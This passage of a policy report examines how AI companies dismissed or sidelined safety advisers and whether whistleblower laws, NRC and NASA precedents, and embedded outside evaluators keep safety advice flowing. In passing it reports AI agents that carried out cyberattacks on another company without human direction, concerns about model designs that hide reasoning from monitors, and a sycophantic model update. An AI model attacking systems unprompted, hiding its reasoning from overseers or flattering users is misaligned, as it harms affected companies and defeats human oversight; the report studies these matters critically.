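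None of the three researchers is known to have taken legal action. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI as saying that California generally protects whistleblowers who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who disclose information to private groups. Bullock knew of no law that would cover sharing information with an outside safety organisation, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. A lawsuit might therefore depend on whether OpenAI dismissed the researchers for what they said internally or for what they told outsiders.

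California sued OpenAI on 16 November over its agents' cyberattacks and the way it tested its models, not over the dismissals. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company put growth and speed ahead of safety, and that it answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. If the case goes ahead, the court could order OpenAI to produce more internal records on testing. Those records might show how leaders responded to safety advice before the breach, but they might not include the file on Korbak, Balesni and Wang.

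## Other dismissals, reassignments and resignations at AI companies

Internal critics had left Google, OpenAI and xAI before October 2026. The earliest of these disputes dates from 2020, so there has been time to see what happened to the critics' advice after they left.

### Dismissals

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied how the company's technology could harm people. In 2020 they and several co-authors wrote a paper about language models. They warned that training ever larger models used a great deal of energy, that the models absorbed prejudices from their training text, and that readers could mistake fluent output for understanding. Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She set conditions for doing so and said that if Google did not meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. On 2 December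 Google told her that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says that Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that its authors had submitted it for review only a day before their deadline. Google also objected to an e-mail Gebru had sent to colleagues criticising its diversity efforts. Mitchell reportedly searched her own work messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, accusing her of moving confidential documents out of the company.

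Google rejected the paper before either woman left, so their departures cannot have caused the rejection. The departures didn't suppress the paper's argument either. It was published in March 2021 as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, and the dispute probably brought it far more readers than it would otherwise have had. Google revised its procedures for reviewing research, put the team under a new executive and went on building larger models. But the paper made no recommendation about a particular product, so it is hard to name a decision that would have gone differently if its authors had stayed.

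Leopold Aschenbrenner's case is closer to the October 2026 dismissals because OpenAI accused him of leaking. He worked on the Superalignment team. In a June 2024 podcast interview, he said he had written a memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most valuable secrets. By his account, he shared the memo with a couple of board members after a serious security incident some weeks later, and the personnel department warned him for sharing it.

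OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, citing a leak. He says the leaked material was a planning document on safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. According to him, the only confidential item OpenAI could point to was a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also says the company told him that it fired him, instead of giving him another warning, because of his earlier security memo. OpenAI denied that the concerns he had raised led to his departure. His is the only public account of that conversation, and he acknowledges sharing an internal document with outsiders.

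The memo had already reached the board when OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, so the dismissal did not suppress it. Two months later, OpenAI gave a board seat to Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency. This was a step towards what Aschenbrenner wanted, but the company may have been responding to other staff, who had also complained about lax controls for years.

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, who was accused of sex discrimination. Her team wrote the rules for how people could use OpenAI's products. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*, she told colleagues that she opposed a planned mode in which adults could have sexually explicit conversations with ChatGPT. She also thought the company's safeguards against child-exploitation material and its measures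 to keep adult content away from teenagers were too weak.

Landymore hints that the accusation, which the employee denies, was connected to a mentoring programme for women she had started at OpenAI, but gives no evidence for this. It would help to know when the male colleague complained. If he did so before she objected to the adult mode, her objection could not have prompted his complaint, although it might still have led the company to treat her more harshly.

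In late March 2026, within three months of her dismissal, OpenAI put its plan for an adult mode on hold indefinitely. Sam Altman had announced the mode in October 2025, with a launch due in the first quarter of 2026. NDTV's *OpenAI Abandons ChatGPT's Adult Mode, Days After Shutting Down Sora* attributes the decision to concerns among staff and investors, and adds that OpenAI wanted to study the long-term effects of explicit content and emotional attachment first. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* says the company's reason was that it wanted to concentrate on other products. "Abandons" in NDTV's title overstates the decision, but the mode still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

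So Beiermeister got much of what she had recommended, though perhaps for commercial reasons. Thubron, in *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim*, reports that an advisory council on well-being had also asked OpenAI to reconsider, so the removal effect was probably small on this question. It may have been larger for her advice on child-exploitation material, because there is no public record of others pressing it after she left.

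The xAI case is the one in which a dismissal may have stopped advice from being heard at all. Devin Kim, an early engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in June 2026. He says he repeatedly warned that releasing the chatbot Grok without proper safeguards would lead to unlawful discrimination and could help people build weapons of mass destruction. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports his claim that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, abruptly fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety.

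According to Kim, Musk ordered proper safety testing and Ba ignored the order. If so, a manager dismissed an adviser before the adviser could present his case to people who might have agreed with him. This resembles the situation Chassang and Padró i Miquel modelled, in which the person who retaliates stands between the informant and someone who wants the information.

One reason for caution is that Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* describes the presentation as one for "the team", which might not have included Musk. It also reports Kim's claim that Musk had to intervene when Ba tried to get round European safety rules. If so, at least one concern had already reached Musk. Kim's calendar invitation would show who was invited, and messages from that week might show whether Ba knew about the talk. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment, and no court had tested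 the claims when eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns* appeared.

Ba left xAI in February 2026. By then, users had caused an international scandal by using Grok to undress people in photographs, including minors. The scandal supports Kim's general complaint about weak safeguards, but it doesn't show that his presentation would have prevented the misuse, since the reports on his lawsuit don't list images among the topics he planned to cover.

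### Closed teams and new titles

Reassigned advisers keep their salaries, so the effect of a reassignment on safety advice depends on whether someone with equal access to the company's leaders takes over their duties. OpenAI has closed or reorganised its safety teams several times since 2024.

OpenAI's Superalignment team began in July 2023 with unusually good access to the company's leadership. Jan Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's co-founder, chief scientist and a board member. Sutskever lost his board seat that November, and both men left in May 2024, when the team closed. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over the research on keeping AI systems under control. He had high standing in the company but no board seat, and he left for Anthropic in August 2024.

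Miles Brundage left OpenAI on friendlier terms in October 2024. He was its senior adviser on AGI readiness, meaning how well the company and the world were prepared for AI as capable as people. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He left largely to publish more freely and be more independent. OpenAI closed his team and moved its members elsewhere, with the economists going to the chief economist. Their research could continue there, but OpenAI is not known to have appointed another senior adviser to advise its leaders on readiness.

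OpenAI set up a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam, a long-serving safety researcher, a month before it closed Brundage's team. In February 2026 it closed the Mission Alignment team too and described the change as routine. *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026) reports that six or seven people moved to other teams. It calls this the second time OpenAI had disbanded a core safety unit, but this count leaves out Brundage's team.

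Achiam became chief futurist, with the job of studying how AI would affect the world. *OpenAI再失一名元老！*, a Taiwanese report by 莊, says he worked closely with Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, so he still had access to at least one senior executive. *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, a Chinese business report by 吕 (2026), describes the new post as nominal and claims that Achiam lost the power to review products before launch. It cites no source for this, and he may never have had that power. Achiam left in July 2026 and said there was no particular reason.

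That month OpenAI also reorganised its product safety staff. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and the safety teams moved under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes Mark Chen, the chief research officer, as saying safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Chen had told staff that faster release cycles made safety harder to coordinate.

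As with the Superalignment staff, working more closely with researchers may get safety advice heard earlier. But Glaese now has to weigh that advice against research goals she is also responsible for. If she decides against the advice, leaders above her may never learn of the objection.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denied this. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams handle biological, cyber and other risks separately. OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin's original article, written before OpenAI replied, said that nobody appeared to have lost a job but that no single team now had an overview of all the risks. Jain might still have one if the specialists tell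 her what they find. As of July she reported to Glaese, so a warning from the biology specialists would have to pass through two managers before reaching Chen or Altman.

| Team | Leader before the change | Where the work went | Equal access to leaders afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, closed May 2024 | Sutskever and Leike | Other research teams, with Schulman leading at first | Less, since Schulman was not on the board |
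| AGI Readiness, closed October 2024 | Brundage | Several teams, including the chief economist's | No known successor as senior adviser |
| Mission Alignment, closed February 2026 | Achiam | Other teams, not publicly identified | Unclear |
| Safety Systems, regrouped July 2026 | Heidecke | Jain, under Glaese | Possibly earlier influence on models, but through a vice president with other goals |

None of these changes shows that OpenAI rejected a particular recommendation. They may have affected how the company handled later recommendations, but an outsider would need minutes or emails to tell.

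### Leaving in public

In May 2024, Leike posted that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Altman soon replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Eleven days after the posts, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee of its board, with Altman among the members. In September it made the committee independent of him and said the committee could delay launches.

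It looks as if OpenAI took Leike's advice after he left, but the company was also about to train a new flagship model and may have planned a committee anyway. Leike went to Anthropic to do similar work. Andrea Vallone, who had worked on how ChatGPT responds to distressed users, later joined his team there, as 莊's report also notes. When safety staff make such moves, their advice goes to a competitor instead.

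Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 was much more public. Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, and was not a safety adviser. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards AI that could improve itself and were "gambling with our lives". According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he urged researchers to demand different conditions and suggested that slowing the race might take agreements between companies or a temporary ban on some kinds of progress.

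Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, later counted 169 million views, 28 times as many as Leike's announcement received. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He also said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Altman endorsed pacing as well.

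The dates alone don't show that Coxon achieved in four days what people inside the companies had failed to achieve in years, because Amodei had already supported the idea in July. That month he signed "Pacing the Frontier", the open letter that Jasmine Wang and other employees of AI companies also signed. insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* lists Amodei's co-founder Jared Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist among the other signatories.

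In insider.gr's translation, the letter's signatories said that industry, government and society might need the option to buy time to deal with new risks. They also warned that competition made it hard for any one company to slow down alone. An executive could sign this in good conscience without slowing development. The letter was more cautious than some later descriptions of it, such as Hindustan Times's, which calls it a call for an international effort to slow AI development.

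Signing a letter with a thousand signatures was much safer for employees than objecting alone. An employer could hardly dismiss everyone who signed, and staff could point out that their own bosses had signed too. The letter's breadth also made it weaker as advice, because it contained no request for a particular company to stop a particular project. No one could therefore say whether a decision-maker had followed it.

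Coxon therefore told Amodei little that he didn't already know, and did not change Amodei's mind on the main point. He may have changed how urgent it seemed to Amodei to repeat his view in public, but this is uncertain because the whole industry was reacting to the Hugging Face breach. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that METR's report on the breach had shocked him too, and he resigned less than two weeks after it came out. Korbak, who had stayed at OpenAI and argued for METR to get more access, therefore contributed to the most widely read resignation in the industry.

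Coxon had already left OpenAI earlier in 2026 and, according to reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. His departure from OpenAI attracted no comparable attention. People outside the companies heard his advice only when he left Anthropic later that year and explained himself publicly. This fits Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice, because the explanation conveyed his advice, while leaving gave people a reason to believe it.

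Explaining a departure doesn't guarantee that people will listen either. Reporter.gr mentions that a safety researcher left Anthropic earlier in the year to take up poetry, warning that the world was in danger. His warning did not lead the heads of the leading companies to call for a slowdown within days. Someone deciding whether to resign in protest can't count on doing as well as Coxon.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, chose to stay. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he publicly called Coxon correct, said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superhuman AI aligned with what people want, and put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10%. Unlike Coxon, Hubinger can still see test results, argue in meetings and object to a specific model. But far fewer people would have noticed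 his remark if Coxon had not resigned first.

By leaving, Coxon spread his advice much further outside the company, including to Senator Bernie Sanders, who said he would soon propose a law to pause AI development. There is little evidence that the advice went further inside. In his essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, which was letting outside evaluators work within the company. He made slowing down depend on agreements with competitors and governments. Coxon had also thought coordination or government action necessary, so Amodei was not rejecting his argument. But Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, two weeks after Coxon left.

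### The directors who dismissed Sam Altman

An organisation can also lose the people who receive advice. On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors (Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the board. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who kept his seat.

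A law firm that reviewed Sam Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, although many people had seen it as a fight between safety and profit. Not all the safety staff sided with the directors. Leike publicly called on the board to resign, and Sutskever signed the employees' letter after voting for the dismissal.

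Toner later said that Altman had misinformed the board several times about the company's formal safety processes, and that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. If she is right, trust and safety are difficult to separate here, because the board lacked information it needed to judge safety advice and had no other way to get it. Bret Taylor, who became chairman after the crisis, replied by citing the law firm's conclusion.

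Toner also said that Altman had tried to have her removed from the board after she co-wrote an academic paper that compared OpenAI's caution unfavourably with Anthropic's. By her account, criticism put a decision-maker's position at risk in much the same way as an adviser's.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but the employees could destroy the company by leaving, and nearly all of them threatened to do so in support of him. Hirschman argued that valued people have influence because they might leave. Here, the people with that influence were a large group of engineers, not a safety specialist. Anyone who later joined the board knew that the dismissal had been reversed.

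There is no public record of the new directors rejecting a safety recommendation that the old board had accepted, so it is unclear whether they took safety advice less seriously. But some advisers lost their contacts on the board. Aschenbrenner had sent his security memo to board members in 2023, and most of that board had left by the time OpenAI dismissed him.

### Why a list of departures gives no rate

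In nearly all these cases, the advice had reached someone with authority before the person who gave it left. The main exception is Kim's presentation, if his account is correct. In almost every disputed dismissal, the company has denied that the advice was the reason and has usually cited the handling of confidential information. This could mean that companies use secrecy rules to get rid of critics, or that people alarmed about a danger are more willing to break those rules to warn somebody.

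The advice also often persisted after the person who gave it had left the job. Google's critics published their paper, the adult mode stalled, and OpenAI strengthened its board's oversight of security. Colleagues, investors or outsiders were usually making a similar case. Advice that only one person could have given would leave no such trace after that person left, so these cases are a poor guide to the size of the removal effect.

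Departures are a poor guide to how often companies punish advisers. Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026) lists senior departures from OpenAI during 2026. The list includes Achiam and Heidecke, but also the heads of revenue and marketing and the former head of applications. The marketing chief wanted to concentrate on recovering from cancer, and the head of applications moved to a part-time role because of her health. It would be wrong to count these departures as an exodus over safety, and even the safety staff on the list did not all leave over a disagreement.

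A rate also needs a denominator. Suppose a company has 300 safety staff, of whom 60 press an unwelcome objection in a given year. Nine of the 60 leave, as do 36 of the other 240. That is 15% of each group, so objecting made no difference to the chance of leaving. Journalists write about all nine objectors, because they have a story to tell, and about three of the others. Objectors then make up three-quarters of a list compiled from press reports, which makes it look as if objecting led to departures. If 18 objectors had left instead of nine, objecting would have doubled the risk of leaving, but their share of the list would have risen only to 86%.

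The number of departures can also grow while the risk stays the same. In March 2026 OpenAI planned to double its workforce to about 8,000, according to Thubron's report on the pause of the adult mode. If the same percentage of staff leave each year, doubling the workforce will double the number of departures. OpenAI also gets so much press attention that its departures may be overrepresented compared with those at xAI or Meta.

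To estimate a rate, a researcher would need a list of everyone who gave safety advice at a company, including those whose advice leaders accepted and those who lost the argument and stayed. Hubinger and a few others have spoken publicly while keeping their jobs, but the great majority of such people are unknown outside their companies.

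## Whether legal protection and independent channels keep advice flowing

If fear of dismissal keeps safety advice from leaders, protecting advisers should lead them to give more of it. The students in Hamburg and the garment workers in Bangladesh spoke up more when someone protected them. The American nuclear industry has had a rule protecting advisers for more than 40 years, long enough to see where it failed.

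### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule 10 CFR 50.7 forbids nuclear companies and their contractors from punishing workers for reporting a suspected violation to the NRC or their employer, refusing to take part in one, or testifying about it. The NRC can fine a company that breaks the rule or suspend its licence, but it can't give the worker the job back. A worker who wants the job back has to complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days. An employer may still dismiss someone who has raised a concern for another, legitimate reason.

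The NRC can also send a company a "chilling effect letter" to ask how the company will make staff willing to raise concerns again. In March 2016 it sent one to the Tennessee Valley Authority about control-room operators at the Watts Bar plant.

The rule was in force throughout the troubles at Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Connecticut. From 1991 the company's own reviews repeatedly found that managers tended to punish people who raised safety concerns, and another review in January 1996 found many of the same problems. The NRC described these findings in *EA-96-439* (1996), the order that finally forced a change. Staff had been taking an average of 42 allegations a year to the NRC, which concluded that the company's internal channels weren't working. Employees believed that the managers responsible for retaliation had not been properly disciplined.

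According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), separate investigations by the Millstone nuclear plant's owner, a contractor and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that safety problems had accumulated because workers feared retaliation. Investigators rarely attribute safety problems to fear so directly. However, fear can't explain everything that went wrong, because the NRC also found that Millstone's managers often identified problems and then failed to fix them.

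Under the order of October 1996, the company could not restart any reactors until it had a plan for dealing with employees' concerns and preventing retaliation. It also had to hire outside overseers who had never been involved in the work they would check. The overseers needed the NRC's approval and could go anywhere on the site. They would survey staff and investigate complaints of harassment. At least every three months, they reported to the NRC and the company at the same time, and the company had to respond to each recommendation. If a worker refused to take a safety concern to either the company or the NRC, the overseers had to pass it to the NRC.

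The NRC approved Little Harbor Consultants for the job. In May 1998 the commissioners agreed that the company running the plant had improved its treatment of concerns enough to support restarting one reactor (NRC, 1999). In his comments on closing the order, Commissioner Diaz found that the company had then sustained a safety-conscious workplace for seven months with little involvement from the consultants. The NRC lifted the order early in 1999 but, according to a later NRC briefing, kept the consultants in place and carried out further inspections.

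These were judgements about conduct, which the number of allegations could not have settled. Workers might take 40 concerns a year to the regulator and 60 to their managers before a reform, and only 20 to the regulator after it. If they now take 160 to their managers, they have probably come to trust their managers, but if they take 30, they may have become more frightened. The regulator sees the same fall in both cases.

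The Millstone case suggests that a ban on retaliation, with occasional fines, can fail for years, and that much stronger measures can work within two years. It doesn't show which of those measures worked, because the company had changed its nuclear leadership, outsiders were watching, and the reactors were earning nothing. The NRC fined the owner $2.1 million for the accumulated safety problems, but the Union of Concerned Scientists reports that repair costs and lost revenue nearly bankrupted it. Managers therefore had a strong financial reason to listen to staff.

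The regulator was not a reliable alternative either. An NRC (1997) staff paper acknowledged problems in how the agency had handled allegations about Millstone, and said that earlier action on previous recommendations might have prevented those problems.

The NRC has procedures for dissent among its own staff too. An employee can refuse to endorse a draft document and have the reasons recorded, or file a differing professional opinion against an established position. A panel then reviews the opinion, a senior manager issues a decision, and the employee can appeal. In a survey described in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #194*, 69% of NRC staff were willing to use these procedures. The article compares this with the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where 70% of workers felt free to raise concerns with management. The NRC kept that plant shut until spring 2004, partly because of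 its poor safety culture.

The comparison is a little unfair to the NRC, because filing a formal dissent is a bigger step than telling a manager about a problem. But if almost a third of staff are unwilling to use a procedure, the number of dissents filed will understate the amount of disagreement.

### NASA's technical authority

The investigators of the Columbia accident wanted engineers to have power as well as protection, so they recommended that NASA set up a technical authority to control safety-related requirements and any exceptions to them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

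NASA began with a single authority under its chief engineer. It later divided the role between the chief engineer, the head of safety and mission assurance, and the chief health and medical officer, who delegate it to specialists at NASA's centres. The programmes they check do not control the specialists' funding. If the specialists disagree with a programme manager, they can take the dispute up their own chain of command, as far as the administrator.

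The arrangement was tested in June 2006, when the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until NASA had dealt with foam that might break off its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He reasoned that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the space station, so the main risk was to the vehicle and the programme. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections but did not appeal, and Discovery returned safely in July.

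Unlike the Challenger engineers' objection, this advice reached the top of the agency intact, and the administrator gave a reason for rejecting it. Both advisers kept their jobs, and NASA promoted Scolese the following year. There is no sign that either was penalised for the advice, and protection can achieve little more than that when a leader disagrees. The safe landing doesn't prove that Griffin was right about the odds.

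The separation of roles later weakened. In 2017 the US Government Accountability Office found that some officials with technical authority in NASA's human exploration programmes also had programme responsibilities, which exposed them to the cost and schedule pressures they were supposed to be free of. The office recommended that NASA stop combining the roles. Giving an adviser a second job can therefore be enough to erode their independence.

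### The law for AI companies

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is the main American law written for safety staff at AI companies. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also regulates the most advanced models. But according to the law firm Davis Polk, it has no whistleblower protections, so staff in New York depend on the state's general law.

| Law or bill | Who is protected | What they may report | Status in November 2026 |
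|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's special rule | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the act | In force |
| California's general law | All employees | Suspected violations of any law, including SB 53 | In force |
| New York's general law | Employees and contractors | Suspected violations, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | In force |
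| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | Applies to the AI Act since August 2026 |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Security lapses, violations of federal law and failures to respond to serious dangers | Pending |

The California Legislature defined catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escape its developer's or user's control.

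Few of the known disputes at AI companies would clearly have met this test. A person, not a model, carried out the Tumbler Ridge attack, and a single shooting might well have too few victims to reach the threshold. Ryan Beiermeister's objections to ChatGPT's adult mode involved none of the three dangers. The two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring came closer, because the models later attacked another company on their own, but the employees would have needed reason to foresee enormous damage. Devin Kim says he warned xAI about weapons of mass destruction, which fits the definition better, but xAI dismissed him before the law took effect.

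The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law's definition of catastrophic risk seems to exclude a risk of 49 deaths, whereas New York protects warnings about significant harm to even one person. It also raises the concern that the difficulty of estimating such risks will discourage people from reporting them. It is unclear which employees are covered, since a court could include everyone who works on information security or only some members of a safety team. Contractors, who often test models for AI companies, are generally left out. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that early drafts covered more people, including contractors.

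SB 53 does more to get warnings past middle managers. AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million must let covered employees report these dangers anonymously. They must tell the employee each month what the investigation has found or done, and share reports and responses every quarter with officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing. Anonymity won't protect an employee much if only two people had seen the test results in the report.

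Employees may use the anonymous channel in good faith, but this rule protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. The Institute for Law & AI notes that someone could therefore use the channel properly, be identified, and have no claim under the rule if the company retaliates.

From 2027, California's attorney general must publish annual summaries of whistleblower reports, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The summaries should at least show whether staff are using the law, though a low number of reports will be as hard to interpret as Millstone's allegations.

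Under the EU directive, companies with at least 50 workers must provide an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Staff can go public if nobody takes suitable action in time or if the danger is imminent. The directive protects only reports of legal breaches, so some warnings about danger are not covered. This limit matters less for the most capable general-purpose models, because the AI Act requires their developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and ignoring such a risk may be a breach.

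The U.S. Senate's proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover more American advisers than SB 53. It would protect warnings about any "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security that a company had failed to address appropriately, and the danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. Its main sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026. It was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January.

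Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* describes a rival approach, a House draft from June 2026 that combines whistleblower protection with a three-year override of state rules on AI development. Depending on the final wording, staff might gain federal protection but lose part of California's.

### Proving retaliation

A hypothetical researcher at a large AI company in California tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. On 3 March she sends two directors her results and warns that the next model is too dangerous to release. On 17 March she sends a summary to an outside safety group for a second opinion. On 10 April the company dismisses her for breaking its confidentiality rule.

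Her case would depend on the retaliation section of SB 53, the California Legislature's *California § 1107.1* (2025). Her job makes her a covered employee, and her test results should give her reasonable cause for the warning, even if the model later turns out to be safe. The section protects disclosures to someone with authority over her. Directors probably qualify, but the company could dispute that.

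She would then have to prove, by the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not", that the warning was a contributing factor in her dismissal. It need not have been the main reason. The 38 days between the warning and the dismissal would help her case a little, but much less than an e-mail in which an executive complained about her memo and asked how to get rid of her.

If she succeeds, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. If the judge thinks there is a 60% chance that it would have, the company meets the ordinary standard but probably not this one. The federal bill takes a similar division of the burden of proof from aviation law. AIWI wants Congress to go further and presume retaliation when a company penalises someone within 90 days of a report, unless the company proves otherwise.

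The message to the outside group is the weak point in her case. SB 53 protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to a private safety group. If the company had already dismissed two engineers for sending similar documents to outsiders, the company might win. If everyone on her team regularly consulted the same group and nobody else was punished, the confidentiality rule would look like a pretext for punishing her.

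The result should be different if her only offence was sending the test results to the directors. A company may not use a policy or contract to stop a covered employee from making a protected disclosure, so if her warning to the directors is protected, the company can't rely on a confidentiality rule that forbids it.

Even if a dismissed employee has a strong case, it may be resolved too late for her advice to affect a release. Under the federal bill, she could go to court only if the Department of Labor had not reached a final decision within 180 days, and the company might have released the model by then. If she won, she would get her job back with double back pay, and her employment contract could not force her into arbitration. AIWI wants the bill to mention shares explicitly because the law on unvested equity is unsettled.

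In California, she has a quicker remedy: she can ask a judge for a temporary order. The judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees, and the order would stay in force during an appeal. It might return her to work before the launch, but it would not require the directors to follow her advice or even discuss it with her.

### Outside evaluators inside companies

The researcher would have been better protected if the company had authorised the outside group to see her results. Some AI companies have begun to make such arrangements.

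Anthropic's October 2026 agreement with METR covers office space, computers, and internal tools and systems, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI ran a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Outsiders who haven't seen the redacted material can't tell whether the redactions protected trade secrets, kept embarrassing conclusions from the public, or did both.

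Under Anthropic's exception for model architectures, staff who came to share the dismissed OpenAI researchers' worry about designs that hide a model's reasoning might not be free to explain it to METR. METR could still test whether a model's written reasoning matches its behaviour, but it would be more likely to discover the problem after the company had built the model.

The consultants at Millstone had a much stronger position than AI companies' evaluators do. The NRC received the consultants' findings when the company did, so the company couldn't edit them first, and the oversight ended only when the NRC was satisfied. AI companies invite their evaluators and can stop doing so. The San Francisco Public Press reports that lawmakers removed third-party auditing from SB 53 before it passed.

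Evaluators can therefore face much the same pressure as employees. They may soften a finding to keep their access, even if their salaries are safe. The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 does not protect them from retaliation. An evaluator that works with several companies depends less on any one of them, but only a few companies are at the frontier, and its most useful experience may come from the one threatening to exclude it.

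### A duty to answer

Protection can increase the amount of advice without increasing the amount that leaders follow. In the example at the start of the report, fear cut the share of hazards that led to action from 28% to 14%. A guarantee against dismissal might get staff to speak as often as before. But if leaders trusted protected advisers less and acted on a quarter of their advice instead of half, the share would stay at 14%.

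All the rules described here let leaders reject advice, but some make it harder to ignore. At Millstone, the company had to respond to every recommendation from its overseers. At the NRC, a manager has to decide on a formal dissent. SB 53's monthly updates are weaker because a company could report each month that it was still investigating and then launch the product.

Outside officials may have little power to make an organisation respond better to a safety warning. The Institute for Law & AI finds that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene over a catastrophic risk if nobody has broken the law. An employee could therefore receive full protection for a warning that no official has the power to act on.

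A company could set itself a stricter rule that, before a launch, the person in charge must answer each serious objection in writing, say what evidence would change the decision, and send both documents to the board. This would take little time when the answer was easy. If the adviser later lost their job, an investigator could use the record to check whether the person in charge had rejected the advice before anyone mentioned a breach of confidentiality.

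### Costs

Every additional person who sees a secret can leak it, including regulators and evaluators with good intentions. California law requires officials to strongly consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before they pass an employee's report to other parts of government. A company can reduce the risk by letting evaluators examine sensitive files only on its own computers, though this protects the files better than the ideas in them.

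False alarms take time to review. If three people spend two weeks on each formal dissent, 50 dissents a year will take 300 weeks of work, or roughly six full-time jobs. That is worthwhile if one of the 50 prevents a disaster, but the reviewers are likely to be specialists who would otherwise be looking for hazards. Protecting only people with reasonable cause should discourage careless reports, though it may also silence an engineer who has a correct suspicion but no data.

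Delay can be more expensive. At Davis-Besse, the owner finished the physical repairs by late 2003 but could not restart the reactor for several more months while it worked on its safety culture. For AI companies, the procedures may be too slow to be useful. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o three days after releasing it, whereas SB 53 requires companies to provide updates on an anonymous report only once a month.

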